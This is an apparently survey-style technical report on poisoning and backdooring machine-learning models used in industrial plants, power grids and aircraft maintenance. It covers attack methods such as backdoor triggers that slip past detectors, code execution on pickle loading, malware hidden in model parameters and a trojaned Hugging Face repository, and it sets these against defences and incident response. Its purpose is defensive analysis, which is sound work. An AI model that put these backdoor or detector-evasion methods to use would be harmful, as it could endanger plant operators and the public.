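When the attacker did not change the commands, the system almost never became unstable. Random noise equal to 20% of the commands also barely affected performance. *Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) found a similar contrast when the defender poisoned the data to mislead an intruder who wanted to model the plant. Calculated changes degraded the intruder's model more than random noise of equal strength.

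The results were less regular when Russo and Proutiere drove the system with a single pulse. With 20% changes to the commands, instability fell from 47.1% of simulations to 1.6% as the changes to the outputs grew. The attack was designed to make the controller fit the clean data badly, which doesn't necessarily make it unstable. An attacker who aimed directly at instability might cause it more often.

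These are simulations of a simple linear system without measurement noise, so the percentages do not carry over to a real tank. They do show that small average errors in the data do not guarantee that the resulting controller is safe. They also suggest checking the recorded commands first, because the plant's own program sent those commands and engineers can compare the record with it.

### Models that plan and forecast for power grids

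Some grid models determine how much power each generator should produce. Conventional software does this by repeated calculation, but a neural network trained on past solutions can do it faster. Agah, Li and Mohammadi (2025), in *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality*, poisoned the demand figures used to train three such networks on a test grid with 200 nodes.

The first network learned to respect the grid's physical limits only through penalties during training. After poisoning, its average error relative to the best solution rose from 11% to 220%, and its answers broke the limits by a wide margin. A second network, which corrects its answers afterwards in a fixed number of steps, did no better. The third converts every answer into one that satisfies the limits, so it never broke them even when trained on poisoned data, and its error rose only from 4% to 11%. The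 attack changed demand figures by up to 75%, which an attentive operator might well notice, and the dataset had only 200 samples, so the comparison between designs is more useful than the size of the errors.

Other models forecast demand or generation, and an attacker can poison a simple one without sophisticated calculation. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) uses a linear regression that predicts electricity demand. If an attacker raised every past demand figure by 10% and left the other data unchanged, such a model would forecast demand 10% too high, and the operator would pay for power nobody needed. Lowering the figures is more dangerous, because the operator may then have too little generation ready and face a blackout.

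*Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested a subtler attack on local grids with solar panels, wind turbines, batteries and electric cars. A forecasting model predicts conditions for the next 24 hours, and an optimiser uses the forecast to plan the day. The researchers planted a backdoor through the training data, so that a chosen pattern in recent readings produces a false forecast. They chose the false forecast for the damage it would do to the plan, whereas earlier backdoor attacks on forecasting models aimed only to corrupt the forecast.

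The tests covered 200 scenarios for each task on each of four standard test networks. When the task was to buy and store power at the lowest cost, plans were on average 1.3% worse than those made with perfect foresight if the model was clean, and 18.5% worse under attack. When the plan also had to control voltages and car charging, the attack widened this gap from 3.1% to 27.8% and raised voltage violations from 0.14% to 0.48%. Without the trigger, the poisoned model forecast almost as well as a clean one, with an average error of 0.172 compared with 0.163 on the 33-node network. Two anomaly detectors did no better than chance at recognising the poisoned data.

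In one case study, the false forecast overestimated solar power, so the batteries did not charge enough beforehand. The grid had to buy electricity at peak prices and interrupt car charging in the evening. When Chen and colleagues assumed that the operator could not reduce car charging at short notice, the optimiser found no workable plan. This was a simulation, and the attacker has to alter both the training data and the later readings. Unlike most poisoning studies, however, the experiment traces the error from the training data to the operation of the grid.

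### Maintenance and detection models shared between companies

The best evidence on maintenance comes from aircraft engines. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (Mitra, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) uses NASA's C-MAPSS dataset of simulated engines that run until they fail. Four operators with 50 engines each trained one model together and shared only parameter updates. The model estimates how many operating cycles an engine has left from its last 30 cycles. It also classifies an engine as close to failure when 30 or fewer cycles remain.

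One malicious operator replaced the last temperature reading at the compressor outlet with an unusually low value in 30% of its training samples. It labelled those samples as healthy, with the maximum of 125 cycles remaining. If the operators had similar amounts of data, this altered about 7.5% of all samples. When the low reading appeared in the test data, the shared model classified the sample as "not faulty" 94.9% of the time. The model's accuracy on ordinary data stayed within the normal variation between training runs. A cruder attack, which reversed and enlarged the malicious operator's updates, raised the typical error to about 84 cycles, which anyone testing the model would have noticed.

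The weak point of this attack is its trigger, a temperature reading 3.5 standard deviations below average. Mitra and colleagues chose that value because it worked well, and they did not check whether a real engine could produce it. The attacker would also have to insert the reading into data from an engine that is about to fail, possibly one that belongs to another airline. A simple check for implausible temperatures might expose the trigger.

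Nijsse and colleagues ran a comparable test on water plants, with a detector instead of a maintenance model. They divided SWaT's recording of normal operation into ten consecutive periods and treated each as a separate site. Three malicious sites placed recorded attacks in a quarter of their data, labelled them normal and repeated them until they made up half of each training batch. The shared detector's ability to recognise the chosen attacks fell by 11.7 percentage points, but its overall F1 score did not fall.

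In the benchmark by Ozbek and colleagues, random injection added records from many attacks, and F1 collapsed. The attackers in the study by Nijsse and colleagues chose a few attacks, did less damage overall and left no trace in the usual score. Seven honest sites also diluted the poison, although real plants would differ from one another more than ten periods from one testbed do. The smaller, less visible effect is more useful to an attacker who plans a specific act of sabotage.

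### Physical consequences of each kind of error

A missed alarm causes no damage by itself, and other safeguards, such as a float switch that closes the valve independently of the model, may still stop an attacker from flooding the tank. But once the attack starts, staff may have only minutes to react. *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) adds that a corrupted model can also report a fault in the wrong place. The repair crew then goes to a working pump while the problem spreads from the faulty one.

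A wrong maintenance date takes effect more slowly. If the forecast for the tank's outlet pump is two months too late, the pump may wear out before anyone inspects it. SWaT has a standby pump that can take over, so the plant might need only one repair. A late date is much more dangerous for an aircraft engine. Mitra and colleagues note that a missed failure can kill people, while an unnecessary grounding only costs money. A date that is too early wastes parts and labour but seldom endangers anyone.

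A badly tuned controller acts immediately and without human help. The controller in the transmission that Russo and Proutiere simulated issues a command every 0.05 seconds. If each command enlarges an oscillation by 5%, the oscillation grows more than tenfold in 2.5 seconds, unless the equipment reaches a physical limit first. A water tank responds far more slowly, but an unstable controller could still drive the valve back and forth until it wears out or the tank overflows.

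Instability is also the easiest of these errors to discover, since operators can see the valve swinging and switch to manual control. Engineers who test a new controller under supervision would probably catch it before it caused damage. A sluggish but stable controller could stay in service for years, wasting energy and wearing out the valve, because operators would probably blame the equipment.

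## Hostile code and hidden behaviour in model artefacts

A plant that downloads or buys a model receives parameters that someone else trained, and often code that someone else wrote. Either can contain an attack, and people call the model "poisoned" in both cases. Malicious code does its harm when a computer loads or installs the model, which may otherwise work perfectly. A backdoor in the parameters takes effect only when its trigger appears in the input, which may be years later.

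### How opening a model file can run code

In a computer's memory, a trained model is a collection of objects, such as tables of numbers and settings. Serialisation converts these objects into a sequence of bytes that a program can store in a file, and loading the file rebuilds them. Most machine-learning engineers work in the programming language Python, which has its own serialisation format, pickle.

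A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding saved objects, and Python carries them out in order. Some instructions supply a number or a piece of text, while others import a function by name and call it. The format needs function calls because Python has no built-in way to rebuild every kind of object. But the function can be almost any that Python can reach on that computer, including one that starts another program. If an attacker adds such a call to the file of the tank's detector, it runs as soon as an engineer loads the file, before the detector processes any readings. It also runs with the engineer's access rights, which may extend to the historian. Python's documentation warns users to load only pickle files they trust.

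Weights-only formats such as safetensors remove this route. A safetensors file begins with a header that gives the name, dimensions, number type and file position of each table of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. For a layer with 64 rows and 4 columns of 32-bit numbers, the header points to 1,024 bytes, which the loader copies into memory. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so an attacker would need to find a flaw in the loading software to run code.

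The numbers are useless, however, without code that connects the layers and prepares the sensor readings. If a supplier ships that code with the model, the plant still runs the supplier's code. As a compromise, some loaders read pickle files but allow only a short list of approved functions. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, now does this by default. The protection works only if every function on the list is harmless.

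### Malicious repositories on Hugging Face

Attackers have been using public model hubs to spread malicious code for several years. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Dark Reading article that reported that Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, hosted 100 malicious models that could execute code.

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which the attack used a script rather than the model's parameters. The repository, or public folder of files, imitated a genuine OpenAI release called Privacy Filter. Its description copied OpenAI's almost word for word but added an instruction to run the script after downloading. The script appeared to load a model while it fetched commands from a public website. On Windows, those commands installed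 a program that stole saved passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and keys for remote servers. On Linux and macOS, this step failed silently.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, considers both numbers almost certainly inflated, so the download figure is a poor guide to the number of victims. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns. The company also found six repositories that another account had uploaded on 24 April. They contained nearly the same script, and their names referred to popular language models. Hugging Face removed the imitation of Privacy Filter.

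A weights-only format would not have protected anyone here, because users started the script themselves. The attackers' web servers may link this attack to an earlier campaign that used a fake package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. That fits the view that model hubs are one more place to spread ordinary malware.

Nothing in the account suggests that the attack was aimed at industry. But an engineer who ran the script on a work computer could have exposed the keys to a plant's servers or cloud storage, and an intruder could use those keys to alter training data.

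### How a model learns a backdoor

*BadNets*, first released by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg in 2017, introduced backdoors in image classifiers. As Reese and colleagues describe the work, a classifier performed well on test data, but a simple visual mark could make it mislabel a stop sign. The backdoor could survive retraining for another task, so a plant that adapts a public model to its own data may inherit one.

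To plant a backdoor through the data, an attacker adds the trigger to some training examples and gives those examples the wrong answer. Training then adjusts the parameters to fit these examples along with all the others. Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, worked out what a forecasting model learns in this way. Let *X* be the recent readings, including the trigger, *Y*₀ the readings that would naturally follow, and Δ the attacker's change to them. If training minimises the squared error, the ideal forecast is

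*f*(*X*) = E[*Y*₀ | *X*] + E[Δ | *X*]

where E[ · | *X*] is the average over all cases with those recent readings. The backdoor is the second term.

Suppose the tank's level would naturally be 650 millimetres after the trigger, and the attacker changes it to 560, 540 and 550 at three places in the training data. These changes of −90, −110 and −100 average −100, so the model learns to forecast 550 whenever it sees the trigger. Varying the changes makes the false records look less alike without weakening the backdoor. If the attacker randomly raised the level by 100 as often as they lowered it by 100, the changes would average zero and the model would learn no backdoor. The false records must therefore shift the level in one direction on average, which gives a defender who has the training data a pattern to look for.

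A backdoor is harder to detect for someone who has only the finished model file. A parameter might be 0.4127 in a clean model and 0.4093 in a backdoored one. Neither value is suspicious, and two clean training runs can differ by much more. A malware scanner would have no known hostile instructions to match, and a test for unexpected network connections would find none, because the model only performs arithmetic.

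An attacker doesn't need the original training data. Reese and colleagues describe a 2018 method that works backwards from a finished model to create substitute data, then retrains the model on that data with a trigger added. Anyone who can download a public model can therefore alter it and upload the result. In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin showed this was practical by altering a language model to spread fake news and hiding it on Hugging Face.

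### Backdoors in detectors and forecasting models

The study closest to the tank example is *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Walita, Erba and colleagues, 2023). The researchers planted backdoors in an autoencoder that monitors BATADAL's seven-tank water network. Their most effective triggers were combinations of on and off states for 12 pumps and valves. Of the 4,096 possible combinations, 4,008 never occurred in the training data. The researchers inserted one of these into otherwise normal records, so the detector learned to accept it. During a later attack, the intruder reports that combination to the detector, whatever the pumps and valves are really doing.

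A backdoor is meant to hide any attack, so the intruder does not have to know in advance which false readings the attack will produce, as they did in the poisoning experiments by Kravchik and colleagues. Walita and colleagues could not reproduce those results on the BATADAL dataset, so they reran the published SWaT setup. Poison prepared for one attack also hid a different attack in 26 of 42 pairings. In practice, the backdoor worked unevenly too.

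| Test of the best backdoor | Clean detector | Backdoored detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attack records caught, average of 14 attacks (trigger added only for the backdoored detector) | 58% | 19% |
| Attack records caught on ordinary test data | 59.7% | 46.5% |
| Accuracy on ordinary test data | 93.6% | 91.9% |
| F1 on ordinary test data | 0.714 | 0.607 |

The backdoored detector missed noticeably more attacks even when no trigger was present, and an engineer who checked the false-negative rate might well have rejected it. Its accuracy barely fell, because most of the test records are normal, and in that respect Walita and colleagues are right to conclude that the backdoor does not dramatically affect ordinary performance.

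The average of 19% also covers widely varying results. The detector missed two of the 14 attacks completely but still caught more than 80% of the records in two others. When the attacker could falsify data only for the pumps and valves connected to one PLC, the average fell much less, from 58% to 52%. A simple rule that raised an alarm at any combination outside the 88 normal ones would expose the trigger, provided someone had compiled the list of normal combinations from clean records.

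The evidence from power systems is mixed. *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* reports that poisoning 10% of the training data was enough for a successful attack on a simulated grid, while accuracy on clean data fell from 0.87 to 0.84. The paper assumes that the attacker can take part in training or at least see the resulting errors, which is a strong assumption for an outsider.

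Forecasting models have proved easier to attack. Obioma and colleagues tested four published attacks on five datasets of road traffic, weather and electricity use, with six types of model. They measured a backdoor's effect as the attack's success with the trigger minus its success without it, so the highest possible score is 1. Some attacks reached 0.998, while BackTime, the earliest of them, averaged 0.644. A small amount of poison is effective partly because training examples overlap. If each example contains 12 past readings and 12 future ones, changing four consecutive readings alters 27 examples.

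Early attacks of this kind altered forecasts up to 12 steps ahead, and *BadTime* (2025) extended the range to 720. With hourly readings, that would be 30 days instead of half a day. A longer range does not necessarily mean more damage. In the hardest grid-planning task that Chen and colleagues studied, BackTime made plans 17.2% worse than those made with perfect foresight, BadTime made them 19.9% worse, and Chen and colleagues' own attack made them 27.8% worse.

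Defenders who control training can reduce these effects considerably. Obioma and colleagues replaced suspicious values in the training data and cut the effect of every attack to 0.096 or less. In the aircraft-engine study by Mitra and colleagues, the backdoor's success rate fell from 94.9% to 2.8% when a filter chose the update that agreed best with the others and each operator kept its own final layer. This defence may work less well against an attacker who knows about the filter. Mitra and colleagues cite other work from 2026 in which poisoning a few layers succeeded up to 97% of the time and got past similar filters.

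### Backdoors in controllers

A backdoor does not require a large neural network. Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, in *BADControl* (2026), planted backdoors in proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers, which are common in industry and have only three parameters. A PID controller calculates its command *u* from the error *e*, the difference between the measured value and the desired one:

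*u*(*k*) = *K*ₚ *e*(*k*) + *K*ᵢ *T* Σ *e*(*j*) + *K*_d [*e*(*k*) − *e*(*k* − 1)] / *T*

Here *T* is the time between measurements, and the sum runs over all errors so far. The three terms respond to the current error, the accumulated error and the rate of change. Engineers often choose the parameters *K*ₚ, *K*ᵢ and *K*_d from recorded data. The researchers altered such data so that the resulting controller behaved normally except that it strongly amplified disturbances at one frequency. Physical disturbances at that frequency act as the trigger, and their effect builds up much as small, well-timed pushes make a swing go higher.

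In the cruise-control tests, the attacker drove in front of the victim's car, speeding up and slowing down in the chosen rhythm. The victim's car crashed every time with the backdoored controller and never with the clean one. In a lane-keeping test, the backdoor made the car steer 62% of the way into the opposite lane. Software that searches for dangerous driving situations found only one crash in 30 trials, so routine testing could easily miss the backdoor.

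These were vehicles, and a large water tank responds much more slowly. The equivalent attack on the tank might open and close a large downstream outlet in a steady rhythm until the level swings too high. The attacker would not need network access at that point. But a controller with three parameters is easier to inspect than a neural network. Engineers with a good model of the process can calculate, before installing the controller, how strongly it amplifies each frequency. Burbano and colleagues included a limit on this amplification in one of their defences, and it prevented crashes in several simulations.

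An attacker can also leave the original parameters alone and add new ones. *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Younesi, Lucia and Youssef, 2026) demonstrates this on a simulated shop robot by attaching a second network to its finished controller. This network receives the robot's position, direction and destination and produces one number, which multiplies the speed of both wheels. The number is normally 1, which leaves the speed unchanged. When the robot reaches a chosen position near its charging station, the number can drop to 0 and stop it, or rise and make it lurch forward.

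The controller has about 100,000 parameters and the added network has about 4,600. Anyone who compares the model's structure with the approved design can see the extra layers. The attacker also has to change how the layers connect. A safetensors file does not store that information, so the attacker would have to change the accompanying code too.

### How TrojAI tested backdoor detectors

A plant that buys a finished model often has neither the training data nor an approved design to compare it with. TrojAI studied this situation. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, launched the programme in 2019, and Reese and colleagues wrote its final report.

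During the programme, the test teams produced 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, in 27 datasets. The models included image and text classifiers, cybersecurity tools, simulated agents and language models with up to nine billion parameters. In each round, research teams developed a backdoor detector using a set of example models and submitted it as packaged software. NIST then ran it, without internet access, on models the teams had not seen. These tests are stronger evidence than most studies in the field, in which researchers test a defence on models they prepared themselves.

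One of the two main approaches the teams settled on was weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running it. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has a reference set of similar ones. It works much less well on large models, where the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant. Most industrial detectors are small, which should help, but a plant that owns one specially trained detector has no reference set.

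The second approach, trigger inversion, searches for an input change that would activate a backdoor. In a typical version, the defender picks a possible target output *t* and looks for the change *δ* that minimises

average of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *t*) + *λ* ‖*δ*‖

The first part is small when adding *δ* to many different inputs *x* makes the model output *t*. The second part keeps the change small, and *λ* sets the balance between them. If a tiny mark makes the model classify every road sign as a speed limit, while forcing any other output requires a large change, the model probably has a backdoor.

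Reese and colleagues report the results as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For example, if two backdoored models score 0.9 and 0.4 and two clean ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the backdoored model scores higher in three of the four backdoored-clean pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

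| Type of model | Rounds | AUC of trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 5 | 0.61 to 0.93 |
| Text analysis | 5 | 0.75 to 0.95 |
| Object detection in images | 2 | 0.93 to 0.96 |
| Simulated agents | 2 | 1.00 |
| Classification of Android apps | 1 | 0.99 |
| Classification of network traffic | 1 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 |

The table makes trigger inversion look better than it is, because it covers only the rounds in which the method performed acceptably. Results also varied widely between teams. In one image round, the AUC was 0.93 for one team and 0.61 for another. The perfect score for language models comes from a test set of only 12 models. None of the datasets contained detectors or forecasting models for plant sensors.

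The equal mix of clean and backdoored models also makes the results look more useful than they would be in practice. If a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, nine out of ten models it flags in a TrojAI round would have a backdoor. If a buyer used it to screen 100,000 models, of which 100 had backdoors, it would flag 90 of those and 9,990 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged models would have a backdoor.

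### Where the backdoor detectors failed

Detectors developed for one type of model often failed on another, and adapting them took the teams considerable work. Even within one type, many detectors were extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the length of training and the form of the trigger. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one team on the test models, but not consistently on a further set of withheld models.

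Detectors failed most strikingly on backdoors that work only some of the time. In the language-model round, the official test used backdoors that succeeded more than 95% of the time, and the top four detectors all had an AUC of 1. When the evaluators tried them on models with less reliable backdoors, the worst result was roughly chance, though the sample was small and included only 12 backdoored models. Weak backdoors are not always harder to find, since the typical loss in a question-answering round was less than 0.05. The failure still matters for plants, because an intruder who can repeat a false reading every few seconds does not need a trigger that works every time.

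The detectors also often raised false alarms over clean models that had learned misleading shortcuts from honest data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut, which Reese and colleagues call a natural trojan, almost as if it were a planted trigger. A fault detector for a tank might learn that a particular valve pattern always accompanies normal operation and then ignore real faults whenever that pattern appears. The plant would need to correct the fault detector in any case, but could not conclude that someone had attacked it.

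Trigger inversion also relies on the trigger being small and consistent, which is more likely for a mark on a picture than for a pattern spread over several sensors and minutes. Obioma and colleagues cite TimeGuard, a study that adapted 13 defences from classification to forecasting. When the attacker had poisoned only some of the sensors, the backdoor's signal was so diluted that searching for the trigger helped little. The water-network detector studied by Walita and colleagues might be an exception. A defender who had recordings of attacks could test them with all 4,096 combinations of pump and valve states to see whether any silenced the alarm, but this would work only for this kind of trigger.

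Backdoor detection also has a theoretical limit. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains certain kinds of model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find, even with access to the parameters. The proof does not cover every model, and ordinary attackers may use much cruder methods, but it rules out a general scanner that could certify any model as free of backdoors.

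### Malware hidden in the parameters

An attacker can also hide an ordinary malicious program in a model's parameters. Changing the last eight bits of a typical 32-bit parameter alters its value by at most about 0.003%, so the model still works and each parameter can hold one byte of the hidden program. The password-stealing program in the Hugging Face case was about 1.1 million bytes. At one byte per parameter, the shop robot's controller would be far too small to hold it, but a language model with billions of parameters could easily do so.

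A program hidden in a model cannot run by itself, because the model processes the program's bytes as numbers. Other code must extract and start it. Defenders can look for that code and for what the program does once it runs, so this threat belongs with conventional malware even though the hiding place is new.

The same is true of hostile pickle files and fake installation scripts. The harm is familiar, the attacker relies on someone opening an untrusted file, and established remedies work: safer formats, malware scanning and limits on what the loading computer can reach. A learned backdoor may also arrive by a familiar route, such as a stolen password or a compromised supplier, but those remedies do not detect it once it is in the model's parameters. Comparing the file with an approved copy helps only if the approved copy is clean. Otherwise the plant has to test how the model behaves, and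 TrojAI's results show that a model can pass such a test and still contain a backdoor.

Plants need both kinds of check. Most behavioural tests require loading and running the model, so engineers should look for hostile code first, then do the tests on an isolated computer.

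## Finding and repairing a poisoned model compared with an ordinary breach

Responding to a poisoned model differs at every stage from responding to an ordinary breach, even when the damage is the same. Suppose the raw-water tank overflows one night. An intruder might have logged in to the PLC with a stolen password and changed its program to hold the inlet valve open. Or an intruder who controlled the level sensor might have sent slightly false readings for weeks until the detector accepted them, then reported a low level while the tank filled.

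| Stage | Changed PLC program | Poisoned detector |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Login records, network traffic and a program that differs from the approved copy | An alarm that failed to sound, or a slow change in the detector's errors that resembles drift |
| Containment | Disconnect the PLC and cancel the stolen password | Cut off the attacker, stop retraining and stop relying on the detector |
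| Investigation | Find out when the intruder logged in and what changed | Find out which training records were false and which models learned from them |
| Recovery | Reload the approved program and close the entry point | Restore an older model or retrain on clean data |

An intruder who edits the historian or replaces the model file also leaves the traces of an ordinary breach, such as a login or a changed hash. Poisoning differs most from an ordinary breach when the false readings enter at the sensor, because each one is a well-formed number from an authorised device.

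### Checking the data for false readings

The simplest way to clean training data is to remove values that are far from the rest. If the tank's level averages 650 millimetres with a standard deviation of 100, a filter might keep only readings within three standard deviations, from 350 to 950. It would remove a reported level of 300 millimetres but keep a false report of 400 from a full tank, because 400 is within that range. The filter would also remove genuine low readings from when the tank fills from empty, and a detector trained without them may raise false alarms at the next start-up.

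Another kind of filter drops the examples that a model fits worst. This filter failed in the TimeGuard study, cited by Obioma and colleagues, because the forecasting models soon fitted the poisoned examples as well as the clean ones. A tighter alarm threshold slows an attacker, and some detectors resist contamination better than others, but neither shows whether the data is clean.

Comparing sensors is more promising, because a believable value can still contradict other measurements. Water that enters the tank must either leave it or raise the level. For a tank with floor area *A*, inflow *Q*ᵢₙ and outflow *Q*ₒᵤₜ, the level after a time Δ*t* should be

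*h*(*t* + Δ*t*) = *h*(*t*) + (*Q*ᵢₙ − *Q*ₒᵤₜ) Δ*t* / *A*

If 2.4 cubic metres of liquid flow into a tank each hour, the tank's floor area is 2 square metres and the outlet pump is off, the level should rise by 20 millimetres a minute. If the level sensor shows a rise of 100 millimetres in ten minutes instead of 200, the sensor or the flow meter is wrong, or the tank is leaking.

This rule comes from physics, so nobody can poison it by altering the plant's records. But if the flow meter reads 1% too high, the calculated level drifts above the true level by 12 millimetres an hour, or 288 millimetres in a day of steady inflow. Engineers therefore have to apply the rule over short periods, and an attacker who shifts the reported level by a few millimetres an hour can stay within the margin of error.

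A float switch at a fixed height avoids this problem. Each time the water reaches a switch at 750 millimetres, the level sensor should also read 750, however slowly the attacker has been working. The switch needs its own cable and network connection, because an attacker who controls both devices can make them agree, as in false data injection on power grids.

Software can also learn how sensors relate to one another. Obioma and colleagues predicted each series of readings from the others at the same moment. On clean traffic and electricity data, the other series explained 93% to 98% of the variation in a typical series. In the weather data, they explained less than half the variation for 4 of the 21 series. Their defence looks for short patterns that recur more often than the daily cycle would explain, then replaces the suspect series' training targets with values calculated from the other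 series. It found 99.8% of the attacked series. When an attacker could test each poison against the defence beforehand, it still found 351 of 352.

These results are strong, but the defence assumes that the attacker controls a minority of the series and that the planted pattern repeats. A slow shift in the tank's level might not repeat. The detector in the tank example also has only three other signals for comparison, while most of the datasets had more than a hundred.

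Engineers can also test each new model on a trusted recording kept offline. If the recording includes a staged overflow, the test will expose a detector that has learned to ignore overflows, but not one that ignores some other attack. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, trained an image classifier with a trigger in 0.1% of its training pictures. The poisoned classifier scored 94.08% on clean test pictures, slightly better than the clean model's 93.35%, even though the trigger worked 99.81% of the time.

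NCSC-NZ and its partners note that a bad score is also ambiguous because it can be a sign of either poisoning or drift, and that the comparison with reference data is invalid if someone has poisoned that data too. They say prevention is often more effective than detection for risks to data.

### A statistical test with a guarantee

In January 2025, Esfandiari and colleagues published a proof that effective poisoning of a dataset is detectable. Their test compares a model trained on data known to be clean with one trained on the suspect data. For each picture and possible label, it uses each model to calculate the share of reference examples that fit their own labels at least as badly as the picture fits that label. A label is plausible under a model if this share is above a chosen threshold. If no label is plausible under both models, the test flags the picture.

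Suppose the picture shows an open valve and the threshold is 0.05. The clean model gives "open" 0.60 and "closed" 0.02, while the suspect model gives them 0.01 and 0.70. Only "open" exceeds the threshold in the clean model and only "closed" does in the suspect one, so the test flags the picture. If both datasets were clean and independent, the test would flag a picture at most 1 − (1 − 0.05)² = 9.75% of the time.

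Much of the guarantee comes from the definition of an effective attack. An attack counts as effective only if the poisoned model accepts only the attacker's label and the clean model rules that label out, so the two models share no plausible label. The proof then shows that such disagreement would be rare without poisoning.

The test worked well in experiments on small photographs and German road signs. With a threshold of 0.05 and triggers in 0.1% of the training data, it missed 2.4% of poisoned photographs and 2.3% of poisoned signs, and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of clean pictures. With triggers in 0.01% of the data, it missed 6.4% of poisoned photographs and 27.5% of poisoned signs. It missed only 9% of pictures poisoned by a subtler attack, which makes tiny changes to pictures and leaves their labels correct.

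None of this applies directly to the tank's detector. Esfandiari and colleagues assume that the order of the records does not matter, but the tank's water level depends on its level a second earlier. They restrict the proof to data with a fixed set of labels and exclude time series. They also assume that the defender has clean data, which a plant often lacks after an attack. In the experiments, the two datasets differed only in the poison, whereas a plant's new data would also differ because of drift. The test would suit the manufacturer that receives pictures of machine parts from its suppliers, if it had enough trusted pictures of its own.

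### Letting separate models vote

Another approach limits the effect of any poisoned records that get through. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed calculation on each record's contents determines which part it belongs to, so adding or removing a record changes only one model.

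Suppose 50 models judge a reading from the tank, and 35 vote for an alarm and 15 against. An attacker who corrupts one model can at most flip its vote, which cuts the lead of 20 by two. Ten corrupted models could force a tie, but with nine the vote is at worst 26 to 24 and the alarm still sounds, even if the defender does not know which models the attacker corrupted or how.

Altering a record can affect two models, because the altered version may belong to a different part of the training data. This vote therefore withstands nine added records but only four altered ones. Levine and Feizi could guarantee the result for at least half of their test pictures against more than 500 added pictures in a set of handwritten digits, but against only nine in a harder set of colour photographs. The guarantee means that poison within these limits cannot have changed the result, which may still be wrong.

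This guarantee fails when sensor windows overlap, because each reading then appears in many training examples. With 12 past and 12 future readings per example, as in the tests by Obioma and colleagues, one false reading changes 24 examples. If software assigns examples to 50 parts at random, the 24 old versions disappear from some parts and the 24 new versions appear in others. On average, this affects about 31 of the 50 models trained on those parts, but the vote can tolerate changes to only nine.

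Engineers can restore the guarantee by dividing the readings into blocks of time before cutting them into windows. If there are 50 one-week blocks and no window crosses between blocks, a false reading affects only one model. An attacker who sends false readings for eight weeks can then affect at most nine models, even if the attack starts midweek, so the alarm still sounds.

*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) covers the case where blocks overlap. If each model learns from *n* periods, an attack covering *t* periods can reach *t* + *n* − 1 models. If each of the tank's models learned from four weeks instead of one, false readings in nine blocks could reach 12 models and turn the vote 27 to 23 against the alarm. In tests on news headlines, with 24 models that each learned from one month, the guarantee covered a sizeable share of headlines against attacks lasting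 up to six to nine months.

The guarantee holds only if the attacker cannot set the timestamps. An intruder who can rewrite a year of the historian's records can reach every block. The vote also cannot withstand an attack as long as one of the simulated SWaT attacks, which would take 11 to 39 weeks with weekly retraining.

The computing and data that voting requires may be less of a problem in a plant than elsewhere. According to *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), voting can require thousands of models and thousands of times more data than a single model needs. But fifty small detectors are practical, and a plant that logs one record a second collects 604,800 records in a week. Varied data is harder to get, and a model trained only on one week in January may mistake normal operation in July for an attack.

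### Containing and investigating the incident

Because the detector stays poisoned after the attacker has gone, engineers have to stop automatic retraining and save copies of the current model and its data. They should also suspend other models that learned from the same readings, such as the forecast for the outlet pump. They have to stop any automatic deletion of old backups, because the oldest copy may be the only clean one. In the meantime, the tank can run on fixed limits and manual checks.

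Investigators trace an ordinary intrusion through logins, connections and changed files. If a model has been poisoned, they also have to find which training records caused its behaviour. Inspecting the model's parameters helps little if the plant has no similar models to compare it with.

*Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* describes a way to trace a wrong output back to the training data. The method estimates how much each training record influenced the output, then repeats the estimate after altering the input in several ways. The influence of poisoned records drops sharply, while that of clean records does not change consistently. Retraining without the suspect records reliably removed the effects of three attacks on image models. Investigators at the tank could start from the false level that raised no alarm, but they would need the exact data used to train the detector.

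Investigators can date the poisoning more simply by testing old versions of the detector. Suppose they feed the false level from the night of the flood to four weekly versions and get errors of 0.31, 0.31, 0.215 and 0.12. The detector raises an alarm when the error exceeds 0.2, so only the fourth version misses the attack. But the third version's error had already fallen halfway to the fourth's, so the false readings probably began before engineers trained the third. Restoring that version would leave a returning attacker with less poisoning to do, so the second is the safer choice. Ordinary drift can also change these errors, so investigators should check the date against calibration records.

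### Patching, rolling back and retraining

A vendor's patch can repair a software flaw, but patching the program that runs the tank's detector would not change what the model has learned. The plant has to restore an older model or train a new one.

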